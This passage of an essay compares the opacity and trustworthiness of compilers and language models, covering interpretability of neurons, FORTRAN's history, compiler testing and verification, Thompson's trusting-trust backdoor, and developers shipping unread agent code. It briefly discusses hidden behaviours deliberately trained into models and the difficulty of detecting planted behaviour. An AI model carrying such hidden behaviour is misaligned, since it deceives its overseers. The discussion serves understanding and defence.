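Dividing the knowledge up like this works only if people can judge the parts separately. Creel takes from Humphreys the idea that a program is transparent when someone can break it into steps that are acceptable both individually and in combination. Compilers suit this approach unusually well because each step of the optimiser takes in a program and outputs a rewritten one that should mean the same. Whoever writes one step can therefore check it without knowing how the others work.

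The division is never perfect. Creel describes climate models that scientists assembled from separate models of clouds, oceans, ice and vegetation. To make the pieces run together, programmers added kludges, local fixes that worked but had no theoretical justification. A model with enough kludges no longer follows the procedure in its documentation, even though people wrote every line of it. GCC dates from 1987 and very probably has kludges too, including some whose authors have left and whose reasons nobody remembers.

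Creel distinguishes three forms of transparency, and a system can have one without the others. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm, or general procedure, a system follows. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that procedure, which takes more than being able to read the code. Run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, with particular data and hardware.

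| Form | Compiler | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Developers know the procedure for most parts | Developers know how the training program works, but little about the procedures that training produced |
| Structural | Knowledge is spread among authors, comments and records | Researchers have traced some mechanisms |
| Run | Developers can print the program after each step | Operators can record and repeat every calculation |

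The repeatable inference in the previous section improved run transparency but neither of the other two forms.

### Written and learned procedures

Several philosophers think neural networks differ from ordinary software here. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, grants that a network is transparent in one sense, since anyone with a copy can look up every weight and repeat every multiplication. But no one designed the procedure that the weights carry out, which arose during training. Duede concludes that networks lack both functional and structural transparency, and that we cannot know which algorithm a network follows. That last claim is too strong, given what Nanda and colleagues discovered. Still, they had to discover it, whereas the programmer who wrote a compiler's multiplication routine knew its purpose before writing it.

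*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (Ratti, 2026) discusses Humphreys's view that people build a network's hardware, software and general layout, but the computer constructs the details of its internal representations. Ratti gives an example from psychiatry. A specialist helping to build a conventional model of brain scans may tell the programmers to measure the thickness of the cortex, because psychiatrists have reasons to think it matters. If a network extracts its own measurements from the raw images, there may be no such reason for choosing them, and they may not match any concept that psychiatrists use.

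The philosopher Florian Boge takes this further by distinguishing opacity about *how* a network learns from opacity about *what* it has learned. He thinks the "how" kind is just more of the complexity found in any large simulation, but the "what" kind is new. Scientists who write a simulation start from a conception of the thing they are simulating, and whatever makes the simulation work is in the program they wrote, whereas those who train a network start from data. Boge cites a particle physics study that compared deep networks with older methods on simulated collisions. The older methods did much better when physicists supplied useful derived quantities, such as the mass of a particle that had decayed before reaching the detector. The deep networks did nearly as well from the raw measurements alone, which suggests that training had produced something equivalent to those quantities. Physicists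 already knew what to look for in this case, but in others a network may depend on a pattern for which nobody has a concept yet.

Søgaard replies that if Boge's "what" opacity is the same as inference-opacity, it can't be unique to neural networks, because people commonly attribute inference-opacity to other learning methods too. That is a good answer to the claim about uniqueness, but Søgaard compares only learned models, not programs that people wrote. His reply therefore leaves open whether this opacity is unique to learned models, which is the question that matters for a comparison with compilers.

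He also argues that a model's history cannot affect its inference-opacity. A random-number generator could, by luck, produce exactly the same weights as months of training, and the two networks would be equally hard to understand. The same reasoning applies to compilers. If someone deleted every comment from LLVM and replaced the variable names with random letters, it would translate programs exactly as before, but anyone who had only that version would have something much more like a network's weights.

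So a system's history affects its opacity only through the knowledge it leaves behind. Søgaard defines opacity by what experts can say "upon inspection", which excludes what an author remembers or wrote down in another document. Humphreys defines it by what a person or group knows, from whatever source, which is closer to what someone relying on a compiler needs. By Humphreys's definition, a written program has an advantage over a learned one even when both are enormous. That advantage shrinks as the program's authors leave and kludges pile up, and as researchers learn how the neural network works.

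### Why training is hard to follow

If a learned procedure has no author to consult, we can instead study the training that produced it, though here too complete records are not enough. Stein and Raidl (2026) observe in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that even a network's designers, who have the training program, its settings and all the data, may not understand how it learned. They attribute this to three features that training shares with complex natural systems such as the weather: sensitivity to starting conditions, feedback, and sensitivity to the surroundings, which for a network means its training data.

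A toy network with just two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows the first two. It multiplies its input by both weights, and training should make it return 1 when given 1, so the product of the weights must end up at 1. The usual method changes each weight in proportion to both the remaining error and the other weight. If w₁ starts at 0.1 and w₂ at 2, the first step, with a typical step size, adds 0.32 to w₁ and only 0.016 to w₂. Each change alters the size of the next one, which is feedback. Training ends with w₁ near 0.49 and w₂ near 2.03. Swapping the starting values swaps the final ones. The two trained networks behave identically, but explaining why their weights differ requires knowing where each started.

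Anyone can follow the training of a network with two weights on paper, but in a network with billions, every step for one weight depends on the current values of many others. Stein and Raidl cite experiments from 2010 in which drawing the random starting weights from distributions of the same shape but different widths changed the test error by up to 12 percent. In a 2015 study, a network trained successfully from one kind of starting distribution but made no progress from another.

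Stein and Raidl point out that meteorologists have only an approximate model of the atmosphere, while a network's designers have an exact description of its training, the training program itself. But the designers cannot foresee, even roughly, what will happen without running it. In the terms of the first section, training can be deterministic and still hard to predict. Stein and Raidl suspect that some of this opacity is permanent, since removing its causes would change how networks learn.

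Some broad features of training are easier to predict than the individual weights. Nanda and colleagues mention that language models' average error in predicting text falls smoothly as the models get bigger, even when their scores on particular tests jump. They also found that the clock mechanism behind their own network's improvement had been growing gradually. The improvement appeared suddenly when training removed the memorised answers that had been masking the mechanism.

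Understanding a trained network doesn't require understanding its training. People could explain the clock method in 2023, but in 2024 *Clustering and Alignment* still described it as an open problem how training produces such methods. Inference-opacity is therefore the more serious obstacle for someone deciding whether to rely on a model's answers. Training-opacity matters more when a model goes wrong and its developers want to know which part of the training was responsible.

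### Readable neurons

Until recently, most researchers thought that the parts of a language model were unreadable as well as numerous. A neuron in a network is a unit that adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a number. Early studies found neurons that responded to several apparently unrelated things, including a well-known one in an image model that responded to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (Duede, 2023) argued that there was no good reason in general to think that a network's individual units stand for particular features of the world.

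Evidence from 2026 points the other way. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that describing a model's workings in terms of its own neurons could be as economical as using the artificial features that researchers had been extracting with a second network. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90 percent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 percent remain mysterious. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 percent of neurons by its most generous measure.

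Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, thinks that many neurons with seemingly unrelated functions started with one function and extended it to related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training, and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what an auditor counts as one function. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), supports the hypothesis with findings that people can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will respond.

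A separate group at Anthropic examined what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it contributes the name "John". They also found that facts are usually spread over many neurons, though those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

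These results remove one obstacle, but size is still a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons a model needs for each token to keep its predictions almost as good. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. A reader might understand every one of those neurons and still be unable to say how they combine to produce a particular program. Søgaard described this situation with his million-question tree.

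If the neuron findings hold up, a language model would be more like a compiler, with mostly readable parts but too many for one person to read. Researchers could divide the reading among themselves, as compiler developers do, or give it to AI agents. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that neurons have already helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had deliberately trained into a model and hidden. Neurons were generally better at detecting harmful text than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained for the job.

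The two would still differ in what people know about each part. A neuron's label is a hypothesis about what the neuron does. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to steam engines. Nobody can call the weak response a fault, because nobody decided what the neuron was for. If LLVM's multiplication routine kept too few digits, a reader could tell from its comment that the code was wrong.

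## C compilers: how they fail and why programmers rely on them

Few people who use LLVM have seen the comment on its multiplication routine, and fewer would think to check it. In the 1950s, some programmers did look through the instructions early compilers produced. How they came to rely on compilers is fairly well documented, mostly by people who built or used FORTRAN. IBM released FORTRAN in 1957, and it was the first widely used high-level language.

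### What the first sceptics doubted

Before 1954, almost everybody programmed in machine code or assembly language. John Backus, who led the FORTRAN project, writes in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that it is hard to convey how sceptical programmers then were about "automatic programming". He recalls that they mainly doubted it could produce fast programs. Existing systems slowed a computer down by a factor of five or ten. Users tolerated this because their computers had no circuits for floating-point arithmetic and already spent most of their time doing it in software, so the extra delay was hardly noticeable. IBM's new 704 had the circuits and did this arithmetic ten times faster, "leaving inefficiencies nowhere to hide". Backus feared that customers would reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones.

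Other first-hand accounts agree. In IUCr's *The genesis of Fortran*, a member of the team recalls that users of IBM's previous machine liked the language but doubted that a compiler could turn it into efficient programs. Grace Hopper, who wrote an early compiler in 1951 and 1952, recalls in *Keynote Address* (1978) that people she calls the Establishment were convinced that the only way to write an efficient program was in octal, a base-eight notation for machine code. She was also told that computers could only do arithmetic and had none of the imagination that writing programs requires. She replied that she could make a computer do anything she could completely define.

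Backus also blames some promoters of the early systems, who credited them with "almost human abilities to understand the language and needs of the user". The systems often turned out to be slow, awkward and full of exceptions. Customers had heard so many such claims that they didn't take the plans for FORTRAN seriously.

### What changed their minds

The case for FORTRAN was mostly about money. Programmers cost a computer centre at least as much as the computer did, and debugging took between a quarter and half of the computer's time. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes a programmer who, after a one-day course, wrote a 47-statement FORTRAN program in four hours. The compiler turned it into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The programmer estimated that writing the instructions by hand might have taken three days and wouldn't have made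 the program noticeably faster.

Customers reported similar savings. Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, cites a contract programming firm's records, in which each debugged instruction cost about a quarter as much with FORTRAN as with assembly language. Users also found that FORTRAN programs ran at about the same speed as handwritten ones. Ryckman, who supervised the computers at General Motors' research laboratories, reports in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks* that within eight months FORTRAN accounted for 40 percent of the work on the laboratories' 704. The cost of a typical program, counting both people and machine time, fell by a factor of two and a half.

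In April 1958, a year after FORTRAN's release, a survey of 26 sites with a 704 found that more than half of them used it for most of their problems. That autumn, reports suggested that the compiler was producing over half of the machine instructions for the 66 or so machines equipped for it. At a conference in 1978, the audience asked Backus why a sceptical public had accepted FORTRAN so quickly. He answered that "mainly it was economics" (*Transcript of Question and Answer Section*).

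The compiler was unreliable when these users adopted it. Backus describes a stream of telegrams, letters and phone calls about bugs, which kept the people who had written its six sections busy until the late summer of 1957. They sent the corrections to every site on punched cards. Ryckman mentions "many translation errors" and says it was fun to scan the machine code and "either marvel at the Translator or question its sanity". The compiler's output often astonished its developers too, although whoever had written the relevant section could explain the result.

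The FORTRAN compiler's output was not always repeatable, either. In *Fortran And The Genesis Of Project Intercept*, Van Gardner, who serviced the computers for IBM, remembers customers at the aircraft maker Lockheed whose programs came out wrong, then came out right when they compiled the same source code again. He changed the compiler's loader so that it added up everything in memory after each stage of compilation and compared the total with the total from a good run. The first mismatch led him to four words of memory that held zeros instead of data, because a magnetic drum had read from the wrong place. The compiler checked each block of data against a stored sum, but an unused area passed because its data and stored sum were all zeros. New vacuum tubes in the drum's counter fixed the fault. Similar failures turned up around the country, and IBM began running FORTRAN on its machines before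 shipping them.

### Did sceptics make today's objections?

Haldar, in *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers*, argues that the debate about AI-written code is "of exactly the same shape" as the one about early compilers. Das (2025) agrees that the objections match "almost point-by-point". The one difference he sees is that programmers keep and edit the code a language model writes, whereas with a compiler they keep the source code and throw the output away.

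The objections are less alike than this suggests. Das's first example is that language models produce bad code, which can mean inefficient or buggy code. In the accounts from the 1950s, compiler sceptics mostly meant inefficient code, while critics of AI code usually worry about bugs. People could settle the first worry by timing a compiled program against a handwritten one, but no measurement that simple shows that a tool's next program will be correct.

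Haldar also says assembly programmers worried about control and couldn't trust what they hadn't written "down to the metal", but doesn't quote anyone from the period who said so. Some may well have thought it, but the surviving accounts come largely from people who favored compilers, and Backus (1976) calls his own recollections "definitely biased impressions". The closest match to a modern objection is the claim Hopper heard, that writing programs takes human imagination. FORTRAN disproved that claim for translating formulas and loops, which its designers had defined completely.

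The history shows that experts can be wrong about what machines will be able to do, and that people will adopt a faulty tool if it saves enough money. It doesn't show that FORTRAN overcame doubts about correctness. Users could tolerate the compiler's errors partly because they could tell them apart from their own. The programmer with the 47 statements traced his wrong results to a statement he had written and corrected it without examining the machine code.

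That wasn't always possible. O'Reilly recalls that each manufacturer's compiler had its own quirks, so assembly language remained the "court of last resort" for finding out why a program failed. Language standards gave programmers and compiler developers a common document to appeal to.

### A correct translation and a wrong one

The C standard defines what a valid program does by its effects, such as what it prints. Semantic preservation therefore only requires a compiler to keep those effects the same, however it rearranges the calculation. A miscompilation occurs when the compiler silently fails to preserve them.

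One small optimisation can show both. In C, `==` tests whether two numbers are equal and `||` means "or". Here are two functions, each with a shorter version:

```
int f(int x) { return x == 2 || x < 5; }    /* shorter: x < 5  */
int g(int x) { return x == 0 || x < -3; }   /* shorter: x < -3 */
```

The shorter version of `f` is correct because 2 is less than 5, so the first test never changes the answer. The shorter version of `g` is wrong because 0 is not less than −3. For x = 0, the original returns 1 (true) and the shorter version returns 0. Both versions return the same value for every other number.

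A compiler can apply this rule safely if it first checks that the number after `==` is smaller than the number after `<`. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports that one version of LLVM got this check wrong. That version compared the two numbers as though neither could be negative. The bits that represent −3 then represent 4,294,967,293, so the compiler treated 0 as the smaller number and shortened `g`.

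Yang and colleagues describe many optimisations as having three parts: an analysis of the program, a safety check and a transformation. Any part can be faulty, but faulty safety checks were the most common cause of the bugs they found. A bug like the one in `g` is perfectly repeatable, and the compiler gives no warning of it.

### Testing compilers with random programs

Yang and colleagues spent three years looking for such bugs with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared what they printed, which let them find bugs without knowing the right output beforehand. A correct compiler must preserve the program's meaning, so if two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. With three or more compilers, the odd one out was probably faulty.

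Comparing compilers' outputs works as a test only if the C standard allows a single answer for the program. The standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, for which a compiler may do anything, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, for which it may choose among several options. Two compilers may both be correct even if they disagree about such a program, for example about whether x + 1 exceeds x when x is the largest possible number.

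Most of Csmith's 40,000 lines are there to avoid such cases. Csmith builds a program piece by piece from a grammar of C that includes loops, function calls, arrays and pointers. It checks which variables each new piece might read or change, and discards the piece if the result could be ambiguous. It also replaces risky arithmetic with calls to small functions that check for overflow. When the finished program runs, it prints a single number calculated from the final values of its variables, so an error almost anywhere can show up in the output.

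The researchers reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested, including several routinely used for safety-critical devices, crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. Of the reported bugs, 79 were in GCC and 202 were in LLVM. GCC's developers classed 25 of the GCC bugs as serious enough to delay a release. Programmers who suspect a compiler bug often turn off optimisation, but this would not have avoided all the bugs. Four of those in GCC and 19 of those in LLVM appeared even with optimisation off, and 11 of these 23 produced wrong code.

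The researchers gave a million random programs generated by Csmith to 10 versions of LLVM and 11 of GCC. The worst version of LLVM miscompiled 7.5 percent of them, and the newest miscompiled about two in a million. Every version of GCC miscompiled less than 0.05 percent. These figures don't show how often a compiler breaks ordinary software, because the programs were deliberately strange and one common bug can cause thousands of failures. LLVM's newest version may also look better than it was, since its developers had been fixing the bugs that Csmith found.

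The method would miss a mistake that every compiler made, because the outputs would agree. In a well-known experiment on other software by Knight and Leveson, programmers who wrote separate versions of the same program made many of the same errors. Yet Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer. They suggest this is because most of the bugs are in optimisers, and each compiler's optimiser works on its own internal form of the program. Separately written compilers therefore seem to provide unusually independent checks on one another.

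Extensive testing had missed the bugs. GCC's own test suite already ran 75 percent of the compiler's lines of code, and adding 10,000 random programs raised that figure by less than half a percentage point. The random programs evidently found bugs by running lines the suite already covered, but with combinations of values and features it had not tried.

*Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (Le, Afshari and Su, 2014) describes a way to test a compiler without a second compiler. Le, Afshari and Su ran an existing program on a particular input, recorded which statements it executed, and randomly deleted some of the others. For example, deleting code that runs only for numbers above 100 can't change the program's output for the number 5. But the optimiser has to produce code that works for every input, so the deletion may lead it to optimise the whole program quite differently.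 If the output for 5 changes, the compiler has a bug. In eleven months the method produced 147 confirmed bug reports for GCC and LLVM, most of them for miscompilations.

### How much the bugs matter

Yang and colleagues had some evidence that these bugs also affect programs people would write, which critics of random testing could doubt. On at least eight occasions, compiler developers marked somebody else's report of wrong code as a duplicate of an earlier report that came from Csmith's tests, so other programmers had run into the same bug independently.

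Marcozzi, Tang and colleagues investigated the question in *Compiler Fuzzing: How Much Does It Matter?* (2019). They chose 45 miscompilation bugs that developers had already fixed in LLVM. Random testing had found 27 of them, and the other 18 had come from users or from attempts to prove optimisations correct. The researchers put each bug back and compiled more than 10 million lines of code, in 309 packages from Debian, a version of Linux. They then compared the machine code with the fixed compiler's output and ran the packages' own tests.

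Almost half of the bugs from random testing changed the machine code of at least one package, usually in a very small part of it. Together they caused only two test failures. Bugs found in other ways did no more damage, with one failure. The researchers examined some of the changes by hand and found that they either made no difference to what the program did or would matter only in very specific circumstances.

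These results are reassuring about ordinary software, although a package's tests can miss failures that its users would notice. They don't show that miscompilation is harmless, because the researchers studied a mature compiler that people had already used to build an enormous amount of software. A bug that broke many common programs would probably not have lasted long enough to be in the sample.

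Programmers who write unusual code are less protected from compiler bugs. Yang and colleagues say that people who work on operating-system kernels, use obscure compiler settings or generate code automatically can run into bugs quite often. They quote an observation that companies with complex software usually have to turn off optimisation for one or two files, whichever compiler they use. The developers of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, said on their website that most problems with compiling it were caused by the compiler.

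### CompCert and its proof

Some computer scientists have tried to rule out miscompilation by proving that a compiler is correct. According to *Technical Perspective*, a commentary in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, pioneers such as Floyd, Dijkstra and Hoare were calling for proofs about programs in the early 1970s, but most of the field long dismissed the idea as unrealistic. CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed in France, shows that a usable compiler can be proved correct.

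The developers first had to define mathematically what C programs and machine instructions do, so that they could state the theorem to be proved. The theorem covers a program's observable behaviour, which includes whether it stops and what it exchanges with the outside world, such as the text it prints. Roughly, if CompCert compiles a program without reporting an error, and the program never does anything undefined, then any observable behaviour of the machine code is one that the definition of C allows for the source program.

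CompCert, like other compilers, translates a program in a series of steps. Its developers proved that each step preserves the program's behaviour, then joined these proofs together. A proof-checking program verified the reasoning. To include the optimisation that broke `g`, the developers would have had to prove it safe for every pair of numbers that passes the safety check, and the proof would have failed on 0 and −3.

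The theorem allows CompCert to reject a program, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. It also doesn't cover programs with undefined behaviour. Finally, it relies on mathematical descriptions of C and the processor, and if either contains a mistake, CompCert can satisfy the theorem and still produce code that fails.

Csmith found problems of both these kinds: mistakes in parts of the compiler that the proof didn't cover, and a gap in a definition. One of the functions that went wrong was this:

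```
int bar(unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression `1 && x` means "1 and x are both non-zero", so its value is 0 or 1. Since −1 is less than either, the function should always return 1, but CompCert's version for PowerPC processors returned 0. The mistake was in the front end, which reads the C text and works out what type of number each expression produces. At the time, the proof began after this stage. Yang and colleagues found five similar bugs there, and partly as a result CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover the front end's conversions between types.

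Two other bugs arose from the description of the PowerPC processor. CompCert produced an instruction that reserved 44,432 bytes of memory, a number too large for the instruction's 16-bit field. The description omitted this limit, so the proof couldn't rule out the mistake. CompCert's developers had assumed that the assembler, the program that turns assembly language into bytes, would reject such numbers, and it did.

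The researchers also found a few crashes, but these don't contradict the theorem, which covers only successful compilations. They didn't find in CompCert the optimiser bugs they had found in every other compiler. By early 2011, they had used about six years of processor time testing it, and its development version was the only compiler in which they could no longer find wrong code using Csmith. Testing can't prove that no bugs remain, but these results supported the proof, and the mistakes that testing exposed were in parts the proof didn't cover.

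### Why people rely on compilers without a proof

Most programmers don't use a verified compiler. Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, points out that GCC, Clang and the main compilers for Java and Rust all have bugs and that nobody has formally verified any of them. Yang and colleagues explain that verification had not spread by 2011 partly because CompCert lacked some useful features of C, and because few compiler developers knew how to write the proofs that each new feature or optimisation would require.

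*AI Won't Eat Compilers* argues that a compiler must fail far less than once in a billion uses, and that people would call one that ever generates bad code "broken". By that standard, every compiler that Csmith tested was broken. The article's point about scale is more useful. GitHub, a website where programmers store and build software, reported running 15,000 build jobs an hour in 2023, or about 130 million a year. If compilers caused one in a billion of those jobs to go wrong, it would happen once every seven or eight years. Nobody has measured the true rate, but with this much use, a bug that affected even a tiny share of ordinary programs would soon affect somebody.

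Heavy use provides evidence only if people notice failures and can tell what caused them. The C standard makes it possible to identify the cause. If `g(0)` returns 0, a programmer can show from the standard that the compiler is wrong, and the compiler's developers can't reply that they understood the request differently. Other compilers make this easier, because the programmer can compile the same function with GCC and see whether the answer changes. Eline thinks the decisive difference from language models is that developers then locate the fault, repair it and add a test to stop it returning.

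A programmer can therefore rely on GCC without knowing how it works or believing that it has no bugs, because many other people have compiled similar code, somebody would probably have noticed a serious fault, and the standard would have settled any dispute about it. This evidence is weaker than a proof, and it is stronger for some code than for other code. A hospital device with a rare processor and a compiler that few people use has much less of it than a web server does.

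### Code that is missing from the source

Reports from other users are good evidence about accidental bugs but poor evidence about a fault that somebody designed to stay hidden. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described such a fault in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Developers usually write a C compiler in C, so they use an existing copy to compile the next one, and the fault depends on this practice.

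Suppose an attacker adds two tests to a compiler:

```
to compile a program:
    if it is the login program, add a secret password
    if it is the C compiler, add both of these tests
    then translate as usual
```

The first test makes every newly compiled copy of the login program accept the attacker's password, though the password does not appear in that program's source code. But anyone who read the compiler's source code would see the test, so the attacker also needs the second one. They compile the altered source code once and install the result as the official compiler. Then they delete both tests from the source.

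From then on, the compiler's source code is clean, but the installed copy is not. When somebody compiles the clean source with the installed copy, that copy detects that it is compiling the compiler and inserts the two tests again. The new copy does the same to the next one. The inserted code has to include a full description of itself, which is possible because programmers know how to write programs that print their own text.

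Somebody could read every line of the login program and the compiler and find nothing wrong. Recompiling everything from source wouldn't help either. Random testing would almost certainly miss the attack, since Csmith is very unlikely to generate a login program. A proof about a compiler's source code doesn't rule out the attack, because another program has to compile that source code, and an attacker could have altered that program. Thompson concluded that "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

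A person could still examine the compiler's machine code, but that would be an enormous task. David A. Wheeler developed a practical alternative, called diverse double-compiling, which he set out most fully in his 2009 dissertation. It requires a second compiler for the same language. Call the suspect compiler A and the second one T. In the simplest case, A's developers made the installed copy of A by compiling A's source code with A itself. The test then has three steps:

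1. Compile A's source code with T. The result is a new copy of A, called A1.
2. Use A1 to compile A's source code again. The result is A2.
3. Compare A2 with the installed copy of A, byte by byte.

A1 will contain different bytes from the installed copy, because T chooses different instructions. But if T translates correctly, A1 must behave as A's source code says, just as an untampered installed copy would. The two must therefore produce identical files when they compile the same source code. If A2 matches the installed copy exactly, the installed copy contains nothing that its source code doesn't account for. If somebody has used Thompson's trick on A, A2 will lack the two hidden tests that the installed copy contains.

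The second step requires deterministic output. If A wrote the time of day into the files it produced, or chose registers at random, A2 could differ from an untampered copy. The earlier compilation that produced the installed copy must also have been deterministic, and the person running the test must use the same settings. The first step doesn't require determinism, because A1's exact bytes don't matter as long as it behaves correctly. T could therefore be the randomised compiler that Van Doren imagined.

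T only has to translate A's source code correctly and not insert the same hidden tests. It can otherwise contain bugs or even malicious code. To defeat Wheeler's method, an attacker would have to corrupt T as well, without knowing which compiler the tester might choose. A's source code must also mean the same thing to both compilers, so it can't depend on undefined behaviour. Like Csmith, the method relies on a common language definition and independently written compilers.

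Wheeler formally proved that the method works under its stated assumptions and tested it on four compilers. One was GCC, and another was a small Lisp compiler containing an attack like Thompson's, which the method detected. A match shows only that the installed compiler corresponds to its source code. Somebody still has to read the source, since it could contain an ordinary bug or a back door.

Ruling out planted behaviour in a trained neural network is harder, because no readable source code specifies what the network should do. An inspector who repeated the training exactly could confirm where the weights came from, but would also reproduce anything planted through the training data. To find planted behaviour, the inspector would have to recognise it in the data or weights, or happen to try an input that triggers it.

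## AI coding agents whose code nobody reads

A programmer who runs GCC's machine code without reading it relies on the C standard and on GCC's record over an enormous number of earlier compilations. Coding agents have no such standard and a much shorter record, so programmers who don't read agents' code before shipping it need other reasons to trust it. In 2026, some well-known programmers were openly shipping agents' code unread and arguing about what those reasons should be.

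### What counts as a good enough reason

On 23 July 2026 Robert C. Martin, who wrote *Clean Code*, a well-known book about writing readable programs, announced that his strategy was to "not read any of the code written by my agents". If he read it, he would lose the speed that makes agents worth using. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) quotes the post, in which Martin says he instead makes the code pass unit tests, tests in a structured form of English called Gherkin, measures of code quality, and mutation testing. In mutation testing, a tool makes a small deliberate mistake in the program, such as changing `<` to `<=`, and runs the tests again. If the tests still pass, they weren't checking that part of the program.

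Noqta's *Uncle Bob's AI Workflow* (2026) quotes Martin as saying that he doesn't review the agents' code for the same reason that he doesn't review a compiler's binary, and that he has learned to trust, "within limits, the output of a properly constrained AI". But someone who compiles with GCC relies on its record with other people's programs and tests their own program mainly to find their own mistakes, whereas Martin relies on tests of each new program to find the agents' mistakes.

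In August Martin was still barely looking at the code, though he called controlling the agents "hard, focussed work". *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code* (Goldsmith, 2026) describes the loop he had settled into, in which one agent diagnoses problems in the running program, another fixes them, another audits the fixes, and another repairs whatever the audit finds. Seemann says that by October Martin had backed away from his harness, the set of constraints around his agents. Seemann also warns that opinions about agents now go out of date within months.

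In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) wants to give up line-by-line reading but keep review, meaning that somebody decides what ships and answers for it. He thinks an industry can stop reading most of its code once it is easy enough to check work that nobody read and to undo failures that the checks missed. He cites an Anthropic analysis of bugs that people had let through and that had caused incidents on its chat website. Anthropic estimated that an automated reviewer checking each change would have stopped about a third of them. Osmani helps build a coding tool and says he isn't neutral.

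He also argues that trust has to come from checks because agents don't reliably give the same answer twice. But an agent that gave the same answer every time would need the same checks, as the repeatable Qwen model showed.

Seemann first responded to Martin's post by asking how anyone could know that unread code was correct, then reflected that reading had never caught every mistake either. He sees no barrier in principle to a process run entirely by language models, which would only have to be better than the human one, just as a self-driving car only has to be better than a human driver. He worries about liability, because even a process that produced fewer defects than any human team would sometimes cause serious harm, and a judge can send the person who approved the release to prison, but not the language model.

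Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, is stricter. Ewerlöf would leave code unread in personal software, prototypes and throwaway scripts whose results somebody can check directly, because failures there do little harm. Ewerlöf also lists cyberattacks, where the damage is intended. In healthcare, finance or aviation, somebody must be accountable, and Ewerlöf thinks nobody can be responsible for what they don't understand.

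Taken literally, that principle would rule out compilers too, since the programmers of a hospital system are responsible for machine code that few of them could follow. But they do understand the source code, which determines what the machine code should do. With an agent, the level above the unread code is a request in English and perhaps some tests. Whether anyone can take responsibility at that level depends on how fully the request and tests specify what the code should do.

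### One request, three programs

Van Doren argues in *Nondeterminism's not the problem* that a user's request to an agent specifies far too little about the program. The Java Language Specification takes 892 pages to define how Java programs behave. If a program behaves differently, the Java tools have a bug that somebody can fix, but there may be no bug to fix when an agent's program isn't what the user wanted. The programmer Keles, writing as alpaylan, made a similar argument in February 2026 in *LLMs could be, but shouldn't be compilers*. Natural language leaves gaps, so many programs can satisfy the same request, and the model has to choose among them.

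Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to "remove duplicate customers from this list". The list begins with the oldest entry:

| Name | Email | City |
|---|---|---|
| Ana Silva | ana@mail.example | Lisbon |
| Ana Silva | ana@mail.example | Porto |
| Ana Silva | silva@work.example | Madrid |

Here is a Python function for the job with one line missing, followed by three ways to complete it:

```
def remove_duplicates(rows):
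    kept = {}
    for name, email, city in rows:
        # one of the three lines below goes here
    return list(kept.values())

kept.setdefault(email, (name, email, city))   # A: oldest row per email
kept[email] = (name, email, city)             # B: newest row per email
kept.setdefault(name, (name, email, city))    # C: oldest row per name
```

Program A keeps the Lisbon and Madrid entries, B keeps Porto and Madrid, and C keeps only Lisbon. If Ana has moved to Porto, her next parcel will go to her old home if A's list is used. If the Madrid customer is a different Ana Silva, C has deleted her. If there is only one Ana and Madrid is her work address, A and B have left a duplicate.

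All three programs remove duplicate customers, so none is a mistranslation of the request. When LLVM shortened the function `g` in the previous section, anyone could show from the C standard that `g(0)` should return 1. The shop owner has no such document, only an intention that wasn't stated in the request.

Van Doren exaggerates in saying that users know "literally none of the properties" of generated code until they inspect or test it. An English request rules out some programs, since one that returned an empty list would be wrong on any reading. C also leaves some things open, but a C programmer can look up what they are in the standard, whereas nobody has a list of the gaps in an English request. The shop owner may never have wondered whether there were two Anas.

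More precise requests would close some gaps. Van Doren replies that a request precise enough to have a defined meaning would start to look like a program, and the user would be writing code again. In this example one more sentence would be enough: "Rows with the same email address are duplicates; keep the newest." But it is hard to know that the sentence is needed. A programmer who replied to Keles tells agents to ask about anything the request leaves open, or to make a choice and log it for review when they are working alone. This helps when the agent notices that it is making a choice.

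### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

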